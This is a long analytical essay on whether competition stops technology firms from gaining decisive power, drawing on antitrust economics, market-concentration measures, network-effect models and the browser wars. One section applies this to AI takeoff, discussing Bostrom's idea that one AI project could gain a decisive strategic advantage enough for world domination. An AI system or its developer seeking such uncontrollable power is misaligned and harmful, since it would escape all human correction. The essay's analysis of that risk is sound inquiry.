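# Does competition stop any one technology firm from gaining decisive power? The record of the Internet and the case of AI

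## What is claimed, and what would count as decisive power?

Technology markets tend to have a leader, and the leader is often far ahead, as IBM was in computers in the 1960s, Netscape was in web browsers in the mid-1990s, and Google is in search today. Economists and competition lawyers have long argued over whether such a lead can become permanent. AI has widened the dispute, because some researchers fear that a single developer could get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. A common reply is that every dominant technology firm so far has met strong challengers, and that AI firms will too.

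In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist Ryan Bourne made the historical case that competition undoes dominant firms. He reviewed companies and products once thought unassailable, from the grocery chain A&P to Myspace and Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and concluded that they "saw their market shares disintegrate in the face of innovative new products". ITIF's *Dominant Companies Are Part of the Tech Industry’s DNA* (2025), from a technology policy think tank, gives a similar account of IBM and AT&T. It acknowledges that governments curbed some of their practices, but argues that "it was changing technology that humbled the giants of the past" and that OpenAI and Nvidia will probably rise and fall in the same way. David Sacks, then the White House special adviser on AI and crypto, wrote in August 2025 that "model companies continue to leapfrog each other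 with their latest versions". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on an economics blog, reprinted his remarks with approval.

None of the three sets out the whole chain from old monopolies to AI. Joined together, their claims give this argument:

1. Dominant technology firms have always met strong challengers.
2. Lasting features of technology markets explain this. New products make old ones obsolete, customers can leave, and the prospect of replacing the leader attracts founders and investors.
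3. AI development shares those features.
4. So no AI developer will gain decisive power, meaning power so great that no combination of rivals, customers and governments could check or reverse it.

Bourne himself claims much less than the conclusion. He argues against antitrust policy that acts on forecasts of future harm, and he grants that "past performance is not necessarily an accurate guide to future outcomes". The word "always" also allows long delays, as his cases show. Kodak sold more than 90 percent of American film around 1920, still had about 90 percent of that market in 1976, and went bankrupt in 2012. A challenger that takes two generations to arrive satisfies the premise as worded, but it would be little help against a firm that held decisive power in the meantime.

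### Four meanings of dominance

Writers on both sides use "dominance" and "monopoly" for at least four different things. Market share is a firm's proportion of the sales, users or traffic in a market, and it depends on how the market is defined. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so much business that the change is unprofitable. Control over adjacent markets means a firm can use its position in one market to gain ground in a neighbouring one, as Microsoft did when it bundled its browser with Windows. Decisive power goes beyond all of these, because governments can still tax, regulate, break up or seize a firm that has no effective competitors.

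Courts have usually inferred market power from market share. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly*, explains why that works badly for digital platforms. Calculating a share requires treating every product as either inside the market or outside it. Newspaper and television advertising must then count either as perfect substitutes for digital advertising or as no competition for it at all, and neither is true. When a platform serves two groups, it is also unclear which group to count. Google hosts over 90 percent of Internet searches, which are free, but its share of spending on digital advertising, which pays for them, was around 29 percent when the article appeared in 2021. Hovenkamp therefore prefers to measure how buyers respond to a change in price, where the data exist.

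Market share can also understate a firm's power. Hovenkamp points out that small firms find it harder to win sales from a large one when fixed costs are high or when the product improves as more people join. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission attributed 60 percent of social networking to Facebook. That share may give Facebook more power than the same share of an ordinary manufacturing market would.

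Myspace had a large market share but little market power, and nothing close to decisive power. Hitwise, a web-measurement company, credited it with 73.4 percent of all traffic to social networking sites in early 2008. Its lead depended on the measure used, since Facebook overtook it in worldwide users that same year. Users paid nothing, so the test of Myspace's market power was whether it could let quality slip and still keep them. It failed that test. Bourne attributes Facebook's rise partly to a friendlier interface and less cluttered advertising, and Myspace's share had fallen to 30 percent by the end of 2009. Myspace also did not control the neighbouring market for online advertising, where it depended on a $900 million contract with Google.

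The argument as a whole faces a difficulty because the once-dominant firms Bourne discusses lacked decisive power even before their challengers arrived. At the height of A&P's success, the federal government prosecuted it and made it close part of its brokerage business. A court ordered the breakup of Microsoft while Internet Explorer was dominant, although the case ended in a milder settlement. The record is good evidence that a large market share does not by itself give a firm decisive power, but weaker evidence that challengers kept these firms from gaining it.

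### The basic terms

The incumbent is the firm that already leads a market when a challenger arrives. Several things can protect it. One is a network effect, which makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging service, for example, is of little use to someone whose friends are all on another one. Another is economies of scale, which means that the cost of each unit falls as a firm produces more. Software is an extreme case because it is expensive to write and almost free to copy. A third is a switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time or data by changing supplier, such as the photographs and contacts that a user has built up on a social network.

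When such forces are strong enough, a market may tip. After that point it moves by itself towards one dominant product, because each new user makes the leading product more attractive to the next. Hovenkamp's example is home video, where VHS eventually beat Betamax because most people did not want to deal with two formats.

Multi-homing, the use of several competing services at once, works against tipping because a network effect does less for an incumbent whose users already have accounts with its rivals. Hovenkamp contrasts phones with credit cards. Most people carry one phone, since a second is costly and adds little, but they carry several cards because an extra one costs almost nothing and some shops accept one but not another. Riders keep both Uber and Lyft on their phones for similar reasons.

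Hovenkamp defines a winner-take-all market as one that ends up with a single seller, and he thinks digital platforms are rarely in one. Bourne argues that even if a market has room for only one firm, other firms can compete to become that firm, as Facebook did. The two writers draw opposite lessons for policy. Hovenkamp thinks antitrust law is needed because platforms can compete and exclusionary conduct can suppress that competition.

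A market is contestable if rivals can enter and leave so cheaply that the threat of entry restrains even a sole seller. Participants in the debate often use the word more loosely. Bourne calls the market for music downloads "clearly contestable" because Napster, Yahoo and others ran stores that competed with Apple's iTunes, which had somewhere between 72 and 88 percent of the market. Those stores show that entry was possible, but not that they restrained Apple.

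### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. By the definition in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, one squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index has a maximum of 10,000, when one firm has the whole market, and approaches zero when there are many firms of similar size. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in the example contributes more than half of the score with 40 percent of sales. A market of *n* equal firms scores 10,000/*n*, so a score of 3,000 corresponds to about 3.3 equal firms. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the score would rise by 400 to 3,400.

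The US authorities regard a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, but that threshold is a policy choice. Under the 2010 guidelines, they presumed a merger illegal only if it left the index above 2,500 and had raised it by more than 200 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 guidelines lowered those figures to 1,800 and 100.

For the argument about challengers, the index's most serious gap is that it does not show whether the same firm stays in the lead. The HHI would remain at 3,000 if the firms with 40 percent and 10 percent changed places every two years, or if the same firm kept its 40 percent for thirty years. The first case fits the claim that leaders keep falling, while the second contradicts it. The index also depends on how the market is defined, and it leaves out firms that might enter, how difficult or expensive it is for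 customers to leave, and any hold the leader has over neighbouring markets.

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Reiko Aoki (2026) of the Japan Fair Trade Commission proposes a dashboard instead. It would track market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs, with weights that differ between technologies and over time. A dashboard fits the question better than a single number, but two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a market is competitive.

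### Two debates that share the argument

In competition policy, the argument is a reply to those who want authorities to act before a firm's dominance becomes entrenched. Bourne's main opponents are the lawyer Lina Khan, who argued that Amazon's low prices could hide a long-run threat to competition, and the economist Jason Furman, who reviewed digital competition for the British government. The stakes are prices, quality and innovation. Advocates already apply this version to AI. The trade association CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications firms, said in November that in generative AI "market leaders keep getting overtaken" while prices plunge. *Why OpenAI could become the next Netscape*, a July opinion piece by Ben-Zur (2026), applies one of the old examples to AI.

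The other debate concerns AI takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether one project might emerge from takeoff with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination" if it chose to. The advantage is relative to its time. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Decisive power is a somewhat weaker notion, since a firm might be beyond anyone's control yet be unable to rule everyone else.

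The usual answer to Bostrom is that rivals will be close behind. An early version appears in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on his book. One estimate discussed there was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A participant objected that controlling a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, would be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that others would more likely confiscate a dominant firm's assets than submit to it. But he thought a very fast change in capability could well give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

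Much of the later disagreement is about that exception. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a sceptic's view that Chinese laboratories would probably follow American ones closely into superintelligence, so the United States could no more keep a monopoly than it could over the atomic bomb, unless the advantage were decisive at once. RAND, the American research organisation, asks in economic terms when an early lead becomes durable. Sacks pointed out that in 2025 the leading models performed about equally well and firms kept overtaking one another, which he said should not be possible after a rapid takeoff. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded from this that the fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched. That inference is sound for the period it covers, but the leapfrogging is much weaker evidence that no firm could break away than that none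 had yet done so. Sacks allowed for this when he wrote that the race "is highly dynamic so this could change".

The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, reaches the same conclusion as Bourne, but their arguments are in some tension. Naam accepts that network effects often produce natural monopolies in technology, such as social networks and operating systems, and argues that AI does not look like those markets. Bourne reasons that AI firms would be vulnerable because the Internet giants were, while Naam thinks they are vulnerable because AI is different. Evidence that Internet dominance has lasted would therefore damage Bourne's argument but barely affect Naam's.

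The two debates also require different degrees of confidence. If a competition authority wrongly trusts that a challenger will come, customers may pay too much for some years. By definition, no one could correct a mistake about decisive power afterwards, so a historical pattern that is reliable enough to discourage a premature lawsuit may not be reliable enough here.

Each step of the argument can fail separately. The claim that dominant firms always meet strong challengers depends on which Internet firms lost their dominance and why, and on how long firms have stayed dominant since the mid-2000s. The appeal to lasting features of technology markets depends on what makes dominance erode or endure, and on whether competition eroded it alone or with help from antitrust law and open standards.

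Whether AI shares those features depends partly on how contested the market for AI models is in 2026. It also depends on whether data and compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, give developers a stronger hold than Internet firms had, and on whether AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into a lasting one. In *Who Wins AI?*, Maximilian Gahntz (2026) describes the structure of the AI market as "not settled" and sketches contrasting futures. In one, capable models become as cheap and interchangeable as generic drugs. In another, each generation needs more compute, data and capital than the last, and only the largest technology companies can keep up.

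The remaining step in the argument is from markets to decisive power. A firm that won the AI market might not hold such power, and then the conclusion could be true even if the premises about challengers were false.

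## What makes dominance in digital markets erode, and what makes it last?

The argument about challengers rests on supposedly lasting features of technology markets. Economists have studied those features closely and have also described others that help a leader keep its position. Most digital markets have some of both. The outcome in a given market depends on which are stronger, and a small difference can be enough to change it.

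### New products and the threat of entry

In *Creative Destruction*, part of *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy*, Schumpeter (1950) argued that economists were focusing on the wrong kind of competition, in which similar firms undercut one another's prices. In his view, a leading firm has more to fear from a new product, technology, source of supply or form of organisation that gives its owner a decisive advantage in cost or quality. In his example from retail, the shops in a neighbourhood may tacitly agree to keep prices high. Another shop of the same kind will not change that, but department stores, chain stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets eventually will.

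Schumpeter thought that such competition "disciplines before it attacks". A firm alone in its field may hold down its prices because it fears a product that nobody has made yet. He expected this in many cases, though not all, and only in the long run.

Parts of Schumpeter's theory are hard to reconcile with the claim that challengers keep every firm in check. He wanted to judge creative destruction over "decades or centuries", and one firm could lead for a very long time within that span. He also held that innovators need protection from competition. Few investors will back a large and risky project if rivals can copy the result at once, so innovators look for patents, secrecy, long contracts or a scale that newcomers cannot afford. The hope of a protected lead therefore helps drive creative destruction. Schumpeter added that his argument was not a case against state regulation.

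Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, developed a precise theory of the threat of entry. Its conditions for a contestable market are much stricter than the loose use of the term suggests. A newcomer must be able to produce as cheaply as the incumbent, and customers must regard its product as equally good. If it leaves, it must be able to recover everything it spent on entering, apart from normal wear on its equipment. It must also be able to judge its prospects by the incumbent's current prices, which in practice means that it can win customers before the incumbent responds.

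Those conditions allow hit-and-run entry. Suppose a sole seller's average cost is $10 a unit, including a normal return on capital, and it charges $12. A newcomer can sell the same product for $11, make a profit, and leave without loss when the incumbent cuts its price. The incumbent can prevent this only by charging $10 from the start, so even a monopolist earns no more than a normal profit.

Digital markets meet some of these conditions. A start-up needs little equipment and can rent computing power. The file-storage company Dropbox, for example, kept its users' files on Amazon's servers for much of its existence, as the legal scholar Hemphill notes in *Disruptive Incumbents* (2019). But if a product fails, a start-up cannot recover what it spent on writing and advertising it. A new social network with no users is also worse than the incumbent's, however good its software. And the incumbent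 can often change a price or copy a feature quickly. Baumol warned that real markets are "rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable" and offered the idea as a benchmark.

AOL, MSN and Yahoo all started social networks to rival Myspace between 2003 and 2005, but none displaced it, according to *Why Online Platforms Lose Sleep Over Disruption*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project's industry-backed blog. Later services, including Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter, overtook them all. Large firms with money and users could evidently enter the market easily, but it took newer kinds of service to displace the leader, which fits Schumpeter's account better than Baumol's.

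### Why a leader may hold back

Incumbents could make the new products themselves. But Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed that a monopolist has less reason to do so than an outsider, because an invention replaces sales from which the monopolist already profits. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose, for example, that buyers take 100 − *p* units of a product at a price of *p* dollars, and that each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $80, selling 20 units at a margin of $20 and earning $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $10, the most profitable price falls to $55, and a sole seller would sell 45 units at a margin of $45 and earn $2,025. The monopolist would gain only $1,625 from the invention, because it was already earning $400. Arrow compared this monopolist with an inventor who licenses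 the method to an industry of many competing firms and can collect the full $2,025 in royalties.

If the improvement is smaller and lowers the cost only to $40, firms can still use the old method and sell at $60, so the inventor can charge a royalty of at most $20 a unit. Buyers take 40 units at $60, so the inventor earns $800 in royalties. A monopolist using the new method would charge $70, sell 30 units and earn $900, which is $500 more than it earned with the old method.

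| Unit cost after the invention | Outside inventor's gain | Monopolist's gain | Outsider's gain as a multiple of the monopolist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $59 | $40 | $20.25 | 2.0 |
| $40 | $800 | $500 | 1.6 |
| $10 | $2,025 | $1,625 | 1.2 |

A monopolist always gains less from an improvement than a firm without a monopoly would, because the new profit replaces profit it already earns. This disadvantage is proportionally largest for minor improvements and shrinks for radical ones, where the old profit is small compared with the new. The same reasoning applies to a new product that makes an old one obsolete.

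Arrow compared closed markets with open ones, and did not show that entrants beat incumbents in a race to invent. He assumed that only the monopolist could invent in the monopolised market, and he counted a temporary monopoly that others can attack with their own inventions as closer to competition. If outsiders can invent too, the incumbent may have the stronger motive. An entrant that gets the invention that lowers the cost to $40 can charge just under $60 and earn about $800, while the incumbent, whose cost is still $60, earns nothing. If the incumbent gets it first, it earns $900. The incumbent would therefore pay up to $900 for the invention, and the entrant only about $800. Hemphill cites a 1982 model by the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery in which monopolists innovate pre-emptively in this way.

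An incumbent that recognises a threat thus has good reason to act first. The business scholar Clayton Christensen explained in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) why it may not recognise one. A disruptive product usually starts out worse by the standards of the incumbent's best customers, but it is cheaper, simpler or more convenient, and it sells to people the incumbent does not much care about. The incumbent spends its money on what its best customers ask for. Meanwhile the newcomer's product improves until those customers find it good enough too, so the incumbent can lose the market even if its managers make a sensible decision at every step.

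Based on these two arguments, a leader seems most vulnerable to a product it has dismissed. Facebook had trouble moving from desktop computers to phones, where the photo-sharing app Instagram grew from 100,000 users in October 2010 to 40 million in April 2012. But Facebook saw the danger in time and bought Instagram in 2012.

### Users with several accounts, and giants from the next market

In *Why the Dynamics of Competition for Online Platforms Leads to Sleepless Nights*, the economist David Evans rejects the idea that online platforms have permanent monopolies. He points to disruption and to competition from platforms that already have some presence in another area. His argument also relies heavily on multi-homing, the use of more than one platform for the same purpose. A newcomer does not have to persuade anyone to leave the incumbent if people can try both, and users can move their activity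 over gradually without losing touch with those who have stayed. Large advertisers, for example, divide their budgets among several platforms, and many drivers work for more than one ride-hailing app.

Evans wrote that multi-homing is so common online "that it is hard to identify exceptions". Google funded an earlier article of his on online platforms, as Evans (2016) acknowledged. *Exclusion in Digital Markets*, by the law lecturer Stylianou (2018), similarly argues that attempts to shut out rivals harm competition in digital markets less than people assume. Stylianou, who also acknowledges financial support from Google, grants that technology creates new ways to exclude rivals, such as building one product into another.

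Exceptions to multi-homing are easy to find. Most people carry only one phone, and firms can buy exclusivity. Hovenkamp recounts that in the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD, both camps paid film studios to release films in only one format, and Sony's payments for Blu-ray were more successful. Multi-homing therefore depends partly on how firms behave, and a leading firm has reason to discourage it.

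Hemphill adds another source of erosion, the "disruptive incumbent", an established giant that attacks another giant's core market. Arrow's replacement effect does not hold it back, because it has no sales to lose in the market it enters. It still has the advantages that Schumpeter saw in large firms, such as money, skilled staff and freedom to plan for the long term. It may even gain from entering a market where it earns nothing. For example, a firm that makes hammers benefits from cheaper nails, so it may sponsor competition among nail makers.

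Google's Android phone software is Hemphill's main success story. Google bought the company behind it in 2005 and released the system in 2008, a year after Apple's first iPhone. By 2019 Android ran on about 76 percent of the world's phones and Apple's system on 22 percent. Other attacks had mixed results:

- Microsoft invested heavily in its search engine Bing from 2009. By April 2019 it handled 25 percent of American searches, but Google's share had stayed at just over 60 percent.
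- Google's social network, Google+, failed. Facebook had regarded it as a threat to its existence and reportedly paid more attention to reliability as a result.
- In 2015 Google led Amazon by 54 to 46 as the place where shoppers began a product search. By 2018 Amazon led by the same margin.

Android entered while the market for touchscreen phones was still new, but Bing and Google+ attacked well-established leaders and failed to displace them, despite the backing of some of the richest firms in the world. A successful attack leaves the attacker strong in two markets. This kind of competition can keep any one firm from controlling everything only while there are several giants of comparable strength that choose to compete. Hemphill calls the rivalry among them "historically contingent" and warns that they might prefer a truce.

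### What holds a leader in place

Around 2019, official reviews in Britain, the European Union and Australia, and a report from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, were much more pessimistic than Evans. According to *Does Antitrust Have Digital Blind Spots*, their common theme was that digital platforms increasingly produce markets in which the winner takes all or most. They could point to several mechanisms that produce such markets.

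A messaging service has direct network effects because each new user makes it more useful to the others. Indirect network effects run between two groups of users. On a travel site, as *Practical competition policy tools for digital platforms* (2020) explains, travellers benefit from more hotels and hotels from more travellers. A new site needs both groups, but neither has much reason to come before the other is there. Network effects therefore protect a large leader, but once users begin to leave, those who remain have less reason to stay, which can speed up the leader's decline.

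How much a network effect protects one firm also depends on who controls the network. iPhone users can call Android users, so buyers of either phone benefit from the whole telephone network. Hovenkamp thinks one of the two systems would probably have taken the market if their users could not communicate with each other.

Economies of scale are a second advantage. Suppose a service costs $100 million a year to develop and run, however many people use it. That is $1.25 per user for a leader with 80 million users and $5 per user for a rival with 20 million. An airline with low costs must leave passengers to its competitors once its planes are full, but, as Hovenkamp points out, a YouTube video can play any number of times. Rivals can survive if the leader charges well above its costs, but a leader that wants to keep them out can charge less.

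Scale also affects quality. Hemphill notes that even a tiny improvement in predicting what users will click on is worth a lot to a platform with a very large audience. In the example above, an improvement that earned 10 cents per user a year would bring the leader $8 million and the rival $2 million. If the improvement cost $5 million a year, only the leader would adopt it, and the gap in quality would widen.

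A person's search and purchase history is one source of switching costs. Hemphill considers this history hard for an entrant to acquire at any price, although extra data bring diminishing returns. A right to move one's data to a competitor helps only in part, because the entrant gets only the raw records of people who move, while the incumbent may already have used everyone's data to train its prediction software and keeps what the software learned.

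Defaults influence what people use even where switching is easy. A default is the option that users get if they do not choose, such as the search engine that comes with a browser. Many people never change it, so the firm behind it receives a steady flow of users whether or not its product is the best. Challengers can use defaults too. Microsoft's other software steered people to Bing, which Hemphill says partly explains Bing's 25 percent share. But a leader that earns more from each visitor can outbid its rivals for a default that is for sale.

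Matthew Hindman, a scholar of digital media, argues in *The Internet Trap* (2018) that success online depends on "stickiness", a site's ability to attract visitors, hold them and bring them back. Small advantages in stickiness compound. Suppose a site keeps 92 percent of its visitors from one week to the next, and every hundred visitors draw in ten new ones. Its audience grows by 2 percent a week. A rival that keeps 93 percent grows by 3 percent. After three years the first site has about 22 times its original audience and the second about 100 times, although a visitor would barely notice the difference between the two sites.

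Large firms are well placed to find such small advantages because they can run many experiments and have enough visitors to measure tiny effects. But the compounding cannot continue forever, because a site eventually runs out of people to attract. Hindman's argument explains how a small advantage becomes a large lead. Whether the smaller site survives depends on whether people who use the larger site stop using the smaller one.

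### A model of two web sites

Maurer and Huberman (2000), in *Competitive Dynamics of Web Sites*, built a model around exactly that question. They worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and wanted to know why a few sites received most of the web's traffic. Their model has one equation for each site, where *fᵢ* is the fraction of the population that uses site *i*:

d*fᵢ*/d*t* = *αᵢfᵢ*(*βᵢ* − *fᵢ*) − Σⱼ *γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ*

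The left side is how fast the site gains users. The first term on the right describes a site without rivals. Its audience grows exponentially at first and then levels off at the site's capacity, *βᵢ*. The growth rate *αᵢ* sets how quickly this happens.

The second term adds up the users that site *i* loses to all the other sites. If people choose their sites independently, a fraction *fᵢfⱼ* of the population uses both site *i* and site *j*. Some of these people decide they do not need both, and the competition strength, *γᵢⱼ*, sets the rate at which they drop site *i*.

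For two identical sites with growth rates and capacities of 1, the equations become:

d*f₁*/d*t* = *f₁*(1 − *f₁* − *γf₂*)

d*f₂*/d*t* = *f₂*(1 − *f₂* − *γf₁*)

An audience stops changing when the right side of its equation is zero. If both sites have users, both brackets must be zero, which gives *f₁* + *γf₂* = 1 and *f₂* + *γf₁* = 1. Unless *γ* is 1, the only solution gives each site a share of 1/(1 + *γ*).

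With a competition strength of 0.5, each site settles at two thirds of the population (1/1.5). The shares add up to more than one because people can use both sites. If people choose independently, four ninths use both, two ninths use only the first, two ninths only the second, and one ninth neither.

With a competition strength of 1.5, the formula gives each site 40 percent, but this balance is like that of a pencil standing on its point. Each site's growth rate at a given moment is the bracket in its equation, and the difference between the two rates is:

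(1 − *f₁* − *γf₂*) − (1 − *f₂* − *γf₁*) = (*γ* − 1)(*f₁* − *f₂*)

The smaller site has the higher growth rate and catches up if *γ* is below 1, while the larger site has the higher rate and pulls away if *γ* is above 1. Suppose the sites start with 41 and 39 percent and *γ* is 1.5. The leader's growth rate is 1 − 0.41 − 0.585 = 0.005, and the follower's is 1 − 0.39 − 0.615 = −0.005. The leader grows while the follower shrinks, and the wider gap in their shares then increases the difference between their growth rates. Eventually the leader has everyone and the follower has nobody, even though the two sites are equally good.

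Maurer and Huberman showed that the threshold is the same for any number of identical sites. All of them survive below it, and only one survives above it. They also simulated sixteen sites whose competition strengths varied at random around an average. With an average of 0.5, all sixteen shared the market, and with 1.5, one site took every visitor. With an average of 1.0, the sites took turns in the lead for long periods, and tiny differences at the start led to quite different paths. In this model, frequent changes of leader are therefore little help in predicting how many sites will eventually be left.

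The stability conditions in the paper also tell us when a newcomer can get started against an established leader. It has almost no users at first, so it can grow only if the rate at which it would grow in an empty market exceeds the rate at which the leader takes users from it:

*α₂β₂* > *γ₂₁β₁*

If the leader has the full capacity of 1 and the competition strength is 0.5, a newcomer can gain a foothold if it would grow just over half as fast in an empty market as the leader did. If the competition strength is 1.5, the newcomer must grow more than one and a half times as fast, so a slightly better product fails completely. A newcomer can overcome this by offering something so much better that *α₂β₂* is very high, as in creative destruction, or something so different that people keep using it alongside the leader, which lowers *γ₂₁*.

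The evidence for the model is thin. Maurer and Huberman pointed out that it agrees with an earlier study by Lada Adamic and Huberman, which found that a small number of sites drew most visitors. But that study explained the pattern by the constant arrival of new sites or by differences in their growth rates, so the pattern fits more than one explanation. The model also leaves out prices, and its parameters never change, whereas real firms spend heavily to change them. It is useful because it shows that a gradual change in how people use rival services can produce an abrupt change in which of them survive.

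### What raises or lowers competition strength

"Competition strength" measures how readily people who use two services give up one of them, not the number of rivals or how hard they try. The name can mislead, because greater competition strength leads to monopoly.

One service is more likely to dominate a market when its rivals closely resemble it, because people have little reason to keep two services that do the same thing. Dominance is also more likely when using a second service requires a subscription, a separate device or time to maintain another profile, or when contracts require exclusivity. It is less likely when apps are free or serve different purposes. Someone may use LinkedIn for work and Facebook for friends, for example. Interoperability, the ability of rival services to work together, also makes dominance less likely, because people can stay with a small provider and still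 reach the customers of a large one.

The strength of competition can also differ between two sites. Someone whose friends are mostly on the larger of two networks has more reason to drop the smaller one. Network effects therefore make *γ* higher for the small site than for the large one, as do switching costs built up over years of use.

People's limited time matters as well. Kleineberg and Boguñá (2014), in *Digital Ecology*, modelled identical social networks that compete for a fixed total of users' engagement. People prefer the more active networks, which makes the large ones larger. Against this, extra engagement yields fewer and fewer additional active users as a network fills up. In a simplified version of the model, where anyone can influence anyone else, *n* networks can coexist stably if:

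*σ* < *L*/*n* − 1

Here *σ* is the strength of people's preference for active networks. If it is 0, activity makes no difference, and if it is 1, a network with twice the active users gets twice the engagement. *L* is total engagement divided by the minimum that one network needs to survive. When *σ* is 0.8, an *L* of 4 is enough for two networks to survive, and an *L* of 8 is enough for four. Kleineberg and Boguñá found that the most likely outcome was a moderate number of survivors. This is closer to what we see online than Maurer and Huberman's result, in which either all competitors survive or only one does.

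In their model, domination by one network is always stable, even where several could coexist, so the outcome depends partly on history. If *σ* rises past the limit, coexistence collapses, and lowering *σ* again does not bring the other networks back. A rule that would have kept a market open may therefore fail to reopen it once one network dominates.

### A checklist for any market

Hovenkamp lists five factors that determine whether one firm will take a whole market: whether incumbents compete stably or customers use several competing services, how well a dominant position withstands technological change, whether costs or network effects require a single firm, how much products differ, and whether services interoperate or share data. The table combines his list with the other mechanisms.

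| Question about the market | Dominance tends to erode if | Dominance tends to last if |
|---|---|---|
| How many services does a typical customer use? | Several, at little extra cost | One, because of cost, habit or contract |
| Do rival services work together? | Customers of one can reach those of another | Each service is closed to outsiders |
| What does a customer lose by leaving? | Very little, because data and contacts can move | A history that is useless elsewhere |
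| How do customers arrive? | They choose for themselves | They follow defaults that the leader owns or buys |
| How do costs behave? | They rise with each customer, or capacity runs out | They are mostly fixed, and the leader can serve everyone |
| How different are the products? | Rivals meet different needs | Rivals offer nearly the same thing |
| What is new technology doing? | It makes the leader's assets less useful | It makes them more useful |
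| Does the leader see threats coming? | It dismisses them, or would lose too much by responding | It copies, pre-empts or buys the challenger |
| Who is in the neighbouring markets? | Several giants with a reason to attack | Nobody strong enough, or giants that have made peace |

A leader's other advantages matter less when customers readily use several services, because challengers can then win customers little by little. If customers use only one service, a challenger gains almost nothing from small improvements and needs a new technology or a very large advantage.

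Ride-hailing is close to the first situation, because riders and drivers use more than one service. Each trip also needs a car and driver, so a leader's costs rise as it serves more people. Home video was close to the second. Once VHS had beaten Betamax, it kept its position until digital discs made tape obsolete. But the winner was a format rather than a firm, because many manufacturers shared the technology under agreed standards.

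## Which dominant Internet firms lost their place, and why?

Most of the evidence that challengers always emerge comes from six cases in which a leader lost its place. The cases involve AOL, Myspace, the browsers Netscape and Internet Explorer, the search sites AltaVista and Yahoo, and the phone makers Nokia and BlackBerry. These leaders lost for quite different reasons, and in several cases the winner was already richer than the firm it beat.

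### Netscape and Internet Explorer

Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994. Within four months, three-quarters of Internet users had adopted it, according to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026). Microsoft estimated that Navigator had more than 80 percent of browser use in January 1996 and Internet Explorer around 5 percent, according to the trial court's findings in United States v. Microsoft (US Department of Justice, 2006). The findings also cite AdKnowledge, a company that delivered web advertisements and logged which browsers displayed them. In its August 1998 figures, Navigator had 48 percent and Internet Explorer 49 percent. Netscape had lost its lead in less than three years. By 2001 its share was down to 12 percent, according to *Is This Time Different?* (Bourne, 2019).

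People who were close to the contest disagree about the cause. Slivka (2021), who founded the Internet Explorer team, credits the browser's quality in *Internet Explorer Has Officially Retired*. He points out that Microsoft installed the browser on every Windows 95 computer from August 1995 but gained only a few percentage points that way. Version 3.0, released a year later, won over the reviewers and passed 30 percent within another year.

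The court agreed that Microsoft needed a good browser to win, but did not think quality alone was enough. By late 1996 the average user could see no significant difference between Internet Explorer and Navigator. A February 1998 Microsoft presentation concluded that many customers saw "no strong reason to switch". Internet Explorer's share also began to grow faster months before version 4.0, which the court considered the first version to beat Navigator in a significant number of reviews.

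The court attributed most of the change to distribution. Microsoft gave its browser away, stopped computer makers from removing it, and made deals with Internet providers. In the most important deal, in spring 1996, AOL agreed to promote Internet Explorer almost exclusively in return for a good place on the Windows desktop (court findings, reproduced by HackerNoon). Microsoft's executives had doubted from the start that a good free browser would be enough, because the public regarded Navigator as "nearly synonymous with the Web" (court findings, US Department of Justice).

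The two accounts are largely compatible. Even with excellent distribution, Microsoft's browser gained little while it was poor, but with the same advantage it took the market once it was as good as Netscape's. Netscape's main weakness was that it needed income from its browser to pay for development, while Microsoft could rely on income from Windows.

### Internet Explorer and Chrome

Microsoft's lead looked much safer than Netscape's ever had. Internet Explorer held more than 95 percent of the American browser market for two years, according to CRN's *IE's Market Share Drops, Security Gaffes To Blame* (2004). Its share began to fall in June 2004, after a series of security failures. Redmond Channel Partner's *IE Usage Falls Below 90 Percent in Both Major Surveys* (2005) reported that it was below 90 percent by March 2005.

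The US government's computer security team had already suggested that people consider alternatives to Internet Explorer when the non-profit Mozilla released Firefox in November 2004. Microsoft was slow to respond. It released Internet Explorer 7 in October 2006, more than five years after version 6, according to Neowin's *A quick look back at Microsoft Internet Explorer 6.0*. Google released Chrome in 2008. Chrome was fast and handled modern web applications well, and Google could promote it to everyone who used its search engine.

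Internet Explorer's share of worldwide use fell below half for the first time in September 2010, according to the web analytics firm StatCounter. Fortune's *Chrome explodes at the expense of IE* (2010) noted that a rival firm still put the share at almost 60 percent that month. Chrome took the worldwide lead in May 2012, by 32.43 percent to 32.12 percent, although Internet Explorer remained ahead in the United States and Britain (StatCounter, 2012). Internet Explorer lost its lead about eight years after its peak.

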